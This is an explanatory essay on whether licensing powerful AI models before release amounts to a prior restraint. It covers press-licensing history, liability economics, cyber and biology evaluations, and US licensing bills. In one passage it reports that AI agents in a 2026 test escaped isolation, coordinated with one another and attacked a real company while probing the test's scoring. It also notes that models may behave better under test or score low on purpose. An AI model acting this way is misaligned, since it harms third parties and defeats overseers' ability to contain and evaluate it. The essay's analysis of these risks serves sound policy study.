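# Licensing Powerful AI Models Before Release, and the Civil-Liberties Objections

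## What is a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order or permission requirement that stops an act before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. In law the act is usually a communication, such as a newspaper article or a film. Some governments and researchers want developers of the most capable AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to obtain approval before they train those models or let other people use them. A rule that makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it is called a licensing regime, and critics of licensing AI models call it a prior restraint. The label matters in the United States because courts there start from a heavy presumption that a prior restraint of speech is unconstitutional, as the cases collected in Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* show.

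### Press licensing in England

The doctrine grew out of a dispute over English printing. Parliament's *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* barred private persons from printing any book or pamphlet until they had entered it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, and obtained a license for the text. The Lord Chancellor or the chief judges licensed law books, a Secretary of State licensed books on history and affairs of state, and the Earl Marshal licensed books on heraldry. Nearly everything else went to the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London or, for books printed at the universities, a chancellor or vice-chancellor. The licenser kept a copy of the approved text so that nobody could secretly change it, and the printer had to reproduce the license at the front of the book.

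The statute also required anyone who set up a press to notify the Stationers first. The joiner who built the press, the smith who forged its ironwork and the founder who cast its type had to give notice too, and anyone who failed to do so faced a £5 penalty. Parliament intended the number of master printers to fall to twenty, not counting those who worked for the king and the universities.

According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), Charles II's government could already use treason law, proclamations and search warrants to ban a work outright or punish its makers later, but these gave officials no control over content before publication. The Act gave them that control from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, when the Commons refused to renew it.

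The House of Commons drew up eighteen reasons for the refusal, and several could also appear in a complaint about AI licensing. The common law could already punish seditious authors without a licensing system. Inspectors of imported books had no deadline, so a shipment could rot at the port while the importer went bankrupt. The Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, so whoever held power could decide what it meant. Royal messengers could search any house by day or night. One clause allowed a single named printer, John Streater, to print whatever he wanted.

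Deazley attributes the lapse mostly to resentment of the Stationers' monopoly, which kept books expensive and badly printed. The monopoly was also the main target of the philosopher John Locke, whose criticisms shaped the Commons' case through his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. But Locke also argued on principle, in a passage that Free Speech History's *1695* reproduces, that a man should have "liberty to print whatever he would speak" and should answer for breaking the law in either speech or print.

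After 1695 the government controlled publication mainly by prosecuting people for seditious libel, the crime of publishing matter likely to disturb the political peace. According to the Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005), the government used that law against a pamphlet that Daniel Defoe published in 1702. Defoe had not needed permission to publish it, but he was still liable for what it said.

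### Near v. Minnesota

American courts inherited the distinction, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which involved no licensing office. A 1925 Minnesota law let courts shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. In autumn 1927 the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis published nine issues, which alleged that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging and that the chief of police shared in the graft. The articles were also crudely antisemitic. The county attorney, whom the paper had accused of knowing about the rackets and doing too little about them, sued to close it. The trial court permanently barred the publishers from producing any newspaper that fit the law's description. If they disobeyed, they faced a fine of up to $1,000 or up to twelve months in jail.

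The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes judged the statute by its effect rather than its form. A publisher who wanted to resume his campaign against officials had to satisfy a judge that his charges were true and published with good motives and for justifiable ends. If he could not, he had to stay silent or face jail, which Hughes called "of the essence of censorship". Hughes relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who held that liberty of the press meant freedom from restraint before publication but not immunity afterwards. The officials and the state could still use libel law, which Hughes considered the proper remedy. Minnesota had argued that it was regulating a scandal-mongering business rather than any particular article. Hughes replied that a publisher "does not lose his right by exercising it", whether he has put out one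 edition or nine.

According to Justia, the four dissenters thought the injunction was not a prior restraint because the term covered only a requirement of advance approval from an executive official. The majority's broader view matters for AI policy because a government can hold back a release without creating anything called a license. Hughes allowed exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Later courts have developed tests for deciding when a restraint may stand.

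The timing matters even though a publisher can end up in jail either way. If the state punishes a publisher afterwards, readers have already seen the words, and everyone can examine the disputed text. Under a prior restraint, the speaker has to wait while the dispute goes on, and an official's mistake can suppress lawful speech that the public never sees. The Supreme Court has said that the "special vice" of prior restraint is that it suppresses speech before anyone has adequately determined that the speech is unprotected. Hughes nonetheless acknowledged that Blackstone's rule was incomplete, because freedom from licensing would be worth little to a printer if the state could later punish harmless publications at will.

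### The legal meaning and the loose one

The Supreme Court defined prior restraints in *Alexander v. United States* (1993) as administrative and judicial orders that forbid communications before they take place. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study sympathetic to AI licensing, distinguishes two forms. A "classic" prior restraint prohibits publication, as the Minneapolis injunction did, while an "administrative" one requires a permit. Courts almost never accept the classic form, but they uphold permit systems that have the right procedural safeguards, such as clear standards, prompt decisions and court review.

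People who argue about AI often use "prior restraint" more broadly, to mean any permission that a government requires before an act. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a possible "full prior restraint regime" in which anyone who wants to release a highly capable new model would have to ask for permission, whether or not the model is speech. This broad sense also covers the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and the permits required to build and operate a nuclear plant. None of these is a prior restraint in the legal sense, because aircraft, medicines and reactors are not communications.

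Both sides confuse the two meanings. A critic who says that AI licensing is a prior restraint and therefore presumptively unconstitutional needs the legal meaning, and so has to show that the license restrains speech. A defender who answers that the country already licenses drugs and airliners has shown only that restraints in the loose sense are common. That doesn't help the defender if releasing a model turns out to be like publishing a book. Complaints about delay, cost or favoritism may be valid whether or not a model is speech, but they don't make licensing presumptively unconstitutional, and they apply to drug approval too.

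### What a developer releases

Knowing what a model consists of helps in deciding which meaning fits. The models in dispute are mainly weights, an enormous collection of numbers that produce the model's behavior when run on suitable hardware. The weights are set by training, in which computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers write the training program, but nobody writes the weights, and Mark and Scher note that even specialists largely do not understand how the numbers work. This is one reason licensing proposals rely so heavily on tests of the finished model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now.

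A developer can offer a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send them. Anthropic, an American developer, has supplied its Mythos model this way to selected companies under a program named Project Glasswing. Anthropic can cut off any or all of these companies at any time, which would end their use of the model but would not undo what they had already done with it.

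With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. Anyone who downloaded the file can copy it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Those copies would keep working even if DeepSeek deleted the original download. The developer also loses control over how the model behaves. Mark and Scher point out that R1 deflects requests to criticize the Chinese Communist Party. Anyone with the weights can try to train the model to stop doing that, or to stop refusing to help with a weapon. A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model after release but cannot recall published weights, so officials who want any say over an open-weight release have a reason to demand that say beforehand.

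Mark and Scher consider licensing at three points: training, the release of weights, and API access. The comparison with the press is closer at some points than at others. Publishing weights looks most like publishing a book, since a file goes out to the public, although Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected speech. Providing API access is closer to running a service, though its product is largely text. Training happens in private and communicates nothing to the public, so a rule against it seems closer to a rule about building printing presses. But Parliament regulated presses in 1662 to control books, and a court that looks to a law's effect, as Hughes did, would ask what a restriction on equipment was for.

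### A ladder of control

Governments have many options short of a license, and people on both sides tend to treat them as the same. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest. Its last column assumes, for the sake of argument, that releasing a model counts as speech. If it does not, every entry in that column becomes "no".

| Measure | What it means for the developer | Prior restraint in the loose sense? | Prior restraint in the legal sense? |
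|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Must publish or file information about a model | No | No |
| Notification | Must tell an authority before acting, then may proceed | Only if it must also wait | Only if it must also wait |
| Voluntary testing | May let officials test the model first, and may refuse | No | No |
| Temporary stop order | Must hold back a particular model while officials examine it | Yes | Yes |
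| License | May not act until an authority approves | Yes | Yes, in the administrative form |
| Ban | May not act at all | Yes | Yes for an order against a specific release; doubtful for a general criminal law |

The "no" beside voluntary testing holds only if developers are free to refuse. Thezvi reports that American developers have agreed to let a federal testing center examine their models, and that the results have had no consequences so far but officials could use them to stop a release. If developers start waiting for approval because they fear the consequences of releasing without it, the practice is de facto licensing, whatever it is called. American officials moved some way in that direction during 2026.

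A temporary stop order may well be harder to defend under speech law than a license, even though legislators may see it as the milder option because it affects one model for a limited time. Justia describes the prior restraint doctrine as essentially a limit on restraints that take effect before a court has finally decided whether the speech is protected, chiefly temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. A permit system with good safeguards may survive a legal challenge where a hurried order to hold everything for ninety days does not.

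Whether a ban counts as a prior restraint depends on the definition. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on development would come close to a classic prior restraint, and they define the term to include statutory prohibitions. The definition in *Alexander* mentions only administrative and judicial orders. Under that narrower definition, a statute that makes it a crime to release a certain kind of model, with prosecution afterwards, works like ordinary criminal law rather than a prior restraint. It might still violate the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, but on other grounds.

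### Four objections

Opponents of licensing make four main objections. The speech objection is that building or releasing a model is a form of expression, so requiring permission first amounts to censorship. The property objection is that a government that forbids owners to use or sell what they have built takes something of value from them and should pay for it. The freedom-of-choice objection is that people and companies are entitled to decide what to do with their models, provided they answer for the harm they cause. The abuse-of-power objection is that officials who can refuse a release will eventually use refusals to reward allies, punish critics or protect established firms.

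The objection from freedom to choose rests on the owner's free-will interest, which is the interest in deciding how to act and answering for the result. The term does not imply that an AI has, or lacks, a will. Locke expressed the same interest in his remark about printing. He was talking about words, but the objection would apply equally to a chemical or a machine. Only the speech objection depends on the legal meaning of prior restraint. Whether the other three are sound does not depend on whether courts treat a model as speech.

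## Why act before a model is released?

Ordinary law mostly lets people act first and answer for any harm afterwards, as Locke wanted for printing. Supporters of government action before a model has caused harm have to explain why this approach would fail for AI. They argue that nobody can recall a model once its weights are out, that a model may have dangerous abilities its developer did not know about, and that a developer may be unable to pay for a disaster. These arguments support control at different times, so someone could accept one and still think that a license to release models is the wrong remedy.

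### Weights cannot be recalled

When a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals and posts them, a court can punish the people responsible but cannot get the copies back. Users may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) that early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, came with a safety filter that a user could disable by removing a few lines of code.

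Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization whose researchers have drafted plans for halting dangerous AI development, so he is not a neutral observer. He starts from a system in which states ban AI training that uses more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. They also move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and inspect one another. Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would make this system harder or impossible to run, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

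| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Continued progress in training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research | None |
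| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can operate without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Hardware explains much of the ratings for dangerous models. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do the calculations, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. Officials can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they are unlikely to find every room with a handful. The weights of the leading open models also take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that waits until the weights are public therefore misses the stage when control is easiest.

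Better training methods would also make the threshold less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of 3, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, for a run of the same length. If it falls by a factor of 60, the run would need fewer than 30 in two years. Because the estimates vary so widely, a government can't know how long a threshold will remain useful.

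Barnett concludes that governments most likely need to prevent the training of a dangerous model, because by the time of release it may be too late. Training ordinarily puts copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions, and nobody has a method of proving to a rival country that every copy is gone. That is a serious problem for a treaty between states that distrust each other. It matters less to a government that only wants to keep a model away from the public, because nobody else has the model until the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, which cannot be undone.

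The ratings are Barnett's own judgments and aren't based on measurements. His category of "catastrophically dangerous" models is also very wide, since it includes any model that someone could modify to help build a harmful one. He admits that there is no clear point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a signal that may come too late. But he gives no way to tell when acting would be too early. His immediate proposals are milder than his argument and don't include a license to release a model. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to rival powers.

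### Dangerous abilities can come as a surprise

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), argued for early intervention when the danger was still mostly a prediction. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear to have the abilities they feared, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. But they thought that the next generation might, and that its developers might not notice.

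A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The white paper's examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real, but the case for acting before release does not depend on them. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. For instance, they found that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Giving it a calculator or a search engine also helped, even without changes to the model itself.

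This argument is awkward for supporters of licensing because it also shows the limits of testing before release. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do. If he is right, officials who examine each model for a few weeks will approve some whose worst abilities are discovered later. Only a developer that hosts its model can then add a filter or withdraw access. The possibility of surprise is therefore one reason to license models in stages, starting with a few users and expanding slowly, and to be particularly cautious about open weights. It is a weaker argument for a single yes-or-no decision.

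Once an ability exists, it tends to spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the files on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The following month, a Stanford group spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using sample answers from an OpenAI model. Other cases were slower. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and other researchers published a similarly capable model two years later. Anderljung and colleagues, who describe these cases, warn that they are not necessarily typical and that some of this copying was harmless or useful. They argue that a criminal who can't afford to create a model needs only access to one that somebody else has created.

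### When the firm cannot pay

Liability is the usual alternative to early intervention. If developers must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and no official has to approve anything. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics at Harvard, worked out when this incentive is too weak. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identified four things that decide between liability and safety regulation:

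- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm
- whether that party might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to administer

Two of the four factors, knowledge of the activity and administrative cost, often favor liability. Firms usually know their own activities better than a regulator does. Courts also spend money only when harm has occurred, while regulators generally incur costs more often (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008). The other two favor regulation when the possible harm is very large or hard to trace.

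Shavell (1983) put this into a formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident would cause harm *h*. Society is best off when *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. But if the firm has assets *y* and victims would sue with probability *q*, it minimizes *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*. The last factor is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because the firm cannot pay out more than it has.

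Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion and a model that could cause $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $50 million would reduce the probability of the disaster by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth one-thousandth of $100 billion to society, or $100 million, which is twice its cost. But the firm can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $20 million to the firm, and a firm that cares only about money will not take it. This assumes that victims would certainly sue. If the chance of a suit were only 50%, the precaution would be worth $10 million to the firm.

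The result depends on the firm's size. With $50 billion or more to lose, the same developer would at least break even on the precaution. Some companies that build frontier models are worth far more than that, so in this example liability would give them enough reason to take the precaution. But the incentive would be weaker than if victims could collect a company's full market value, because that value would probably collapse after a catastrophe, before they could collect. Even without that collapse, a trillion-dollar harm would bankrupt most of these companies.

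Courts can sometimes make up for a low chance that a firm will be sued by raising damages. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the probability of liability, so a firm that expects to be held liable for one harm in four would pay four times the harm when it is. In the example, damages would be $400 billion, but the increase would not deter a firm that cannot pay even $100 billion. Open weights make the problem worse because the person who misuses a downloaded model may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, and a court may decide that the developer did not cause the harm.

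Liability can fail in the way that supporters of early intervention claim, but it does not follow that governments should license releases. Shavell lists several responses to firms that cannot pay, including safety regulation, criminal liability, and a minimum level of assets for anyone who takes part in a dangerous activity. In his model, regulation means a standard of care that firms must meet in order to operate, and inspectors could enforce such a standard without approving each model. He also shows that a regulator who cannot tell firms apart will set one standard for all of them, which makes the safer firms spend too much on precautions and the riskier ones too little. Liability can correct some of this by pushing riskier firms beyond the standard. Shavell therefore finds that combining the two is usually best, with a more lenient standard than regulation alone would need. If firms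 have very little to lose, though, liability adds nothing, and only the standard makes them take precautions.

Whether the company or the government knows more about the risk is harder to judge for AI than for a factory. A developer knows how it trained its model and what its tests found, but government specialists may know more about weapons or the weaknesses of important computer networks. In Shavell's extended model, which covers a case like this, regulation can help by correcting firms that underestimate the danger.

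### Attacks on computer networks in 2026

In 2026 some of the predictions about cyberattacks began to come true, at least in tests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the attack simulations, it has to carry out many steps in sequence, as a real intruder would.

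Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated takeover of an entire corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

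AISI tested a newer version about a month later. The newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts, according to the institute's report, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could be luck, so completing the second is better evidence of progress.

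In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, though it is unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

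Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, mentions skeptics' observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt that a high test score means disaster soon after release. But OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could monitor and withdraw it, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen if someone published the weights of an equally capable model.

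During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. That August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

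This happened during testing, before any public release, so a license that applied only at release would not have prevented it. If such a license required more tests of dangerous abilities, it could create more occasions for such accidents. The incident is better evidence for rules about how developers contain their models during training and testing. Liability might also handle this case reasonably well, because there was an identifiable victim, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within about a week, and OpenAI is a wealthy company. People who favor early intervention worry about harms that lack those features.

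### Laboratory novices and failed forecasts

The evidence on biology is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI chatbots and the other had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, so there was no sign that the chatbots helped people finish.

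The trial does not settle the matter, because only about nine people finished in either group, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit and even some harm. The models also dated from mid-2025. Still, the trial directly tested whether AI knowledge turns into laboratory skill, and its result should lower confidence in claims that rest only on a model's answers to written biology questions.

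Anderljung and Hazell suggest restricting what AI can do when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Other measures can help against weapons made in a laboratory, because a person with a design for a toxin still needs ingredients and a means of spreading it, and governments already control many of the chemicals involved. A network attack may need little beyond the model, a computer and an internet connection, so the case for controlling the model itself is stronger. But the same model can also help defenders find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would use.

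Critics also doubt that governments can foresee which technologies will be dangerous. In *Law Proofing the Future*, legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues against early legislation. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it and then regulate it. His examples of past alarms include novels, comic books, radio and video games. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed, changing information they would need to write good rules, and that general laws on injury, contracts and crime can deal with AI as harms appear.

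Dickinson is right that early alarms about technology have often been wrong, but some forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Anderljung and colleagues cite evidence that models improved on standard tests significantly faster than forecasters had expected, and AISI had to raise its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were improving. People may have overestimated the harm that new technologies would do and still underestimated what AI would be capable of. Dickinson's objection is strongest against a ban on training, because officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. Officials who can test a finished model have less to forecast, although they still have to guess what people will do with it.

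His preference for waiting also assumes that society will be able to learn and recover from the first serious harm. This is reasonable for most technologies. The arguments about published weights and firms that cannot pay apply where that assumption fails.

### How much time a hold buys

Suppose a government tests a new hosted model, finds it dangerous, and orders its developer to delay release. The benefit depends partly on how soon somebody else publishes an equivalent model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. If that average still holds, an open-weight model of similar general ability would be available about when a ninety-day hold ended, possibly from a foreign developer that the government could not stop.

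The average may be misleading for any particular danger, because an open-weight model can match a closed one on general tests and still be worse at breaking into networks. Delaying a release can also slow developers who imitate the model. The Stanford group copied ChatGPT's behavior by training on answers from an OpenAI model. It could not have done this if OpenAI had kept that model private. The delay would not set back developers who work independently.

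A few months could still be useful if banks, hospitals and software companies used early access to a model to repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. This was the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It works best for dangers that defenders can fix quickly. Three months would help much less against a new biological weapon if the only good defense were a vaccine that took years to develop.

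A country that holds back a model cannot stop the capability from spreading for long unless other countries do the same. Barnett accepts this, and says that almost any lasting restraint would require international inspection. Without inspection, a government may keep a model from its own citizens for a year while people elsewhere run a foreign equivalent on their own machines. What those citizens lose by waiting then has to be weighed against whatever the government gained in the first few months.

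## What would a licensing regime require?

A licensing law has to settle which models it covers, what their developers may not do without permission, and how officials decide whether to give it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product and can stop the firm from going further based on the results. A duty to test and report, without the power to refuse, is not a license in this sense. Most American proposals borrow the combination of required testing and the power to refuse from the regulation of medicines or aircraft.

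### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained control over new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company had checked only the flavor, appearance and fragrance of its liquid strep medicine, which contained a poison used in antifreeze. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI models, recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. Today a company tests a drug on animals, then on healthy volunteers and then on patients. It files all the results, and FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug.

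Approval of a new aircraft design involves more negotiation. The manufacturer consults the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) early, and together they plan ground and flight tests to show that the design meets federal safety rules. Salvador prefers this model because AI developers also start with a design and go through an expensive build before they have something to test. The FAA can still intervene after approval, as it did in 2024 when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX airliners until inspectors had checked them.

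Nuclear permits also cover construction, so officials can intervene before anything dangerous exists. A license to train a model would work similarly. Carpenter and Ezell note that a company can hardly create a new reactor outside the regulatory system, and for now a very large training run is also hard to hide. But unlike a reactor, a finished model can be copied and stolen. Salvador also cites advanced reactors when acknowledging the complaint that approval rules slow innovation.

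### Where drug approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell think simply copying the FDA would be a mistake. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. A model's abilities change when somebody trains it further or connects it to new software, so results from one version may reveal little about another, and a law has to say when a changed model becomes a new product. A company that builds a product on top of a model may also make decisions that affect safety without having the original developer's information or staff.

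Drug testers usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure them and estimate how often they will happen. There are no established warning signs that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

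A thief could use an AI model that failed its tests, whereas a failed drug normally goes unused. Officials may also not know that the tests took place, because AI developers can test models privately and record the results as they like. Drug trials involve registration, hospitals and outside scientists.

These problems are most serious for a license that certifies a model as safe in general, and less serious if officials ask a narrower question, such as whether a model can take over a simulated corporate network. Testers can already measure that ability. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. They point out that drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and that decades of experience led to the present system. They also accept that learning by experience is a poor plan if the first severe harm is hard to recover from.

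### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

In a 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one option among several. Governments could instead set standards, require developers to report on their models, and let a supervisory authority punish violations. If those measures were not enough, governments could license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development. The paper did not set out a full application procedure.

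In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a federal AI law. According to Salvador, it would make licenses depend on risk management, testing before deployment, control of training data and reporting of incidents. Regulators could audit companies that applied for licenses. Because the framework was an outline, it left much of the procedure open.

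The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went much further in its *Model Legislation* (2024), a complete bill with permits, hardware monitoring, new liability rules and emergency powers. The bill had no congressional sponsor at first, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later the group published a successor centered on testing.

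Two bills reached the Senate. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have let a Commerce Department office prohibit the deployment of a model that posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying a model.

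The 2025 evaluation bill does not create a full license, although its sponsors had called for licensing in 2023. A developer that refuses to participate may not deploy, but the bill does not let officials block a participating developer because its model did badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an independent blog, still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and predicts that active regulation would follow. Congress would have to pass another law first, but the bill directs the Secretary of Energy to recommend licensing requirements within 360 days.

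The table compares the four proposals that specify a procedure. Their thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training (10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

| | Center for AI Policy | Salvador | Romney bill | Evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Monthly tests from 10²⁴ operations; permits for models with dangerous or frontier abilities | More than 10²⁶ operations, with some flexibility | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
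| What officials control | Hardware, training, possession of weights, deployment | Training and deployment | Deployment | Deployment, through compulsory participation in tests |
| Who must persuade whom | Developer must persuade a panel | Developer must persuade the agency | Officials must find that risks remain | No decision on the results |
| Time limit | 60 days | Timetable negotiated with the developer | 90 days | None |
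| Changing the threshold | Agency reviews it every year | Agency may include unusual models below it | Commerce recommends changes at least every two years | Congress must approve a new definition |

None of these proposals has become law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the Romney bill as defunct. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* page showed no action on the evaluation bill since its referral to committee on September 29, 2025. A draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes a title with similar section headings, so some of the text may survive in another bill.

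### Which models need a license?

A compute threshold is popular because a developer can estimate its training computation before it starts, and officials can check the figure later. The Romney bill would have required owners to report data centers capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a center, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Most universities and small companies train nothing that large, so they would not need a license.

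Officials could instead look at what a model can do. The Center for AI Policy's bill combines the two approaches, according to *RTFB*, thezvi's section-by-section reading of it. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁴ operations would register their plans and run tests every month. If a model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks, they would have to stop training and report it, because it would need permits. Test scores track danger more closely than a count of operations does, but a company could spend heavily before learning that it needs permission. It would also have a reason to make its model score badly.

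A law could also name the developers it covers. This would make clear who needs a license, but a new developer with an equally capable model would be exempt until officials added it to the list.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that they go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Salvador points out that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, or weights. By late 2023 Mistral-7B could outperform it with 7 billion. The fortyfold drop in parameters overstates the drop in computation, because a smaller model can be trained on more data.

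But Barnett's estimates of yearly efficiency gains apply directly to computation. Even under the lowest estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. The Romney bill would have allowed two years between reviews, and Congress would still have had to act on the recommendations.

Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and could overwhelm the agency with applications. Anderljung and colleagues reply that computation should serve only as a first filter, which officials refine as they learn which features matter. Salvador would let the agency call in a model below the threshold if it had an unusual design. One could also reply that the first model with a dangerous ability will often come from one of the largest training runs, so a fixed threshold could catch that model even if it missed later, cheaper imitations.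 That could give defenders time, but it would not stop the ability from spreading.

The more freely officials can change the threshold, the less certain developers are about what the law will cover. The evaluation bill gives them the most certainty because Congress would have to approve any new definition, but the old definition could easily be outdated by the time Congress acts.

### Which act needs permission?

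*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes separate licenses for hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft could need a license for a data center, and OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, also describes a simpler version with only a deployment license, which officials would refuse if the developer had trained the model unsafely.

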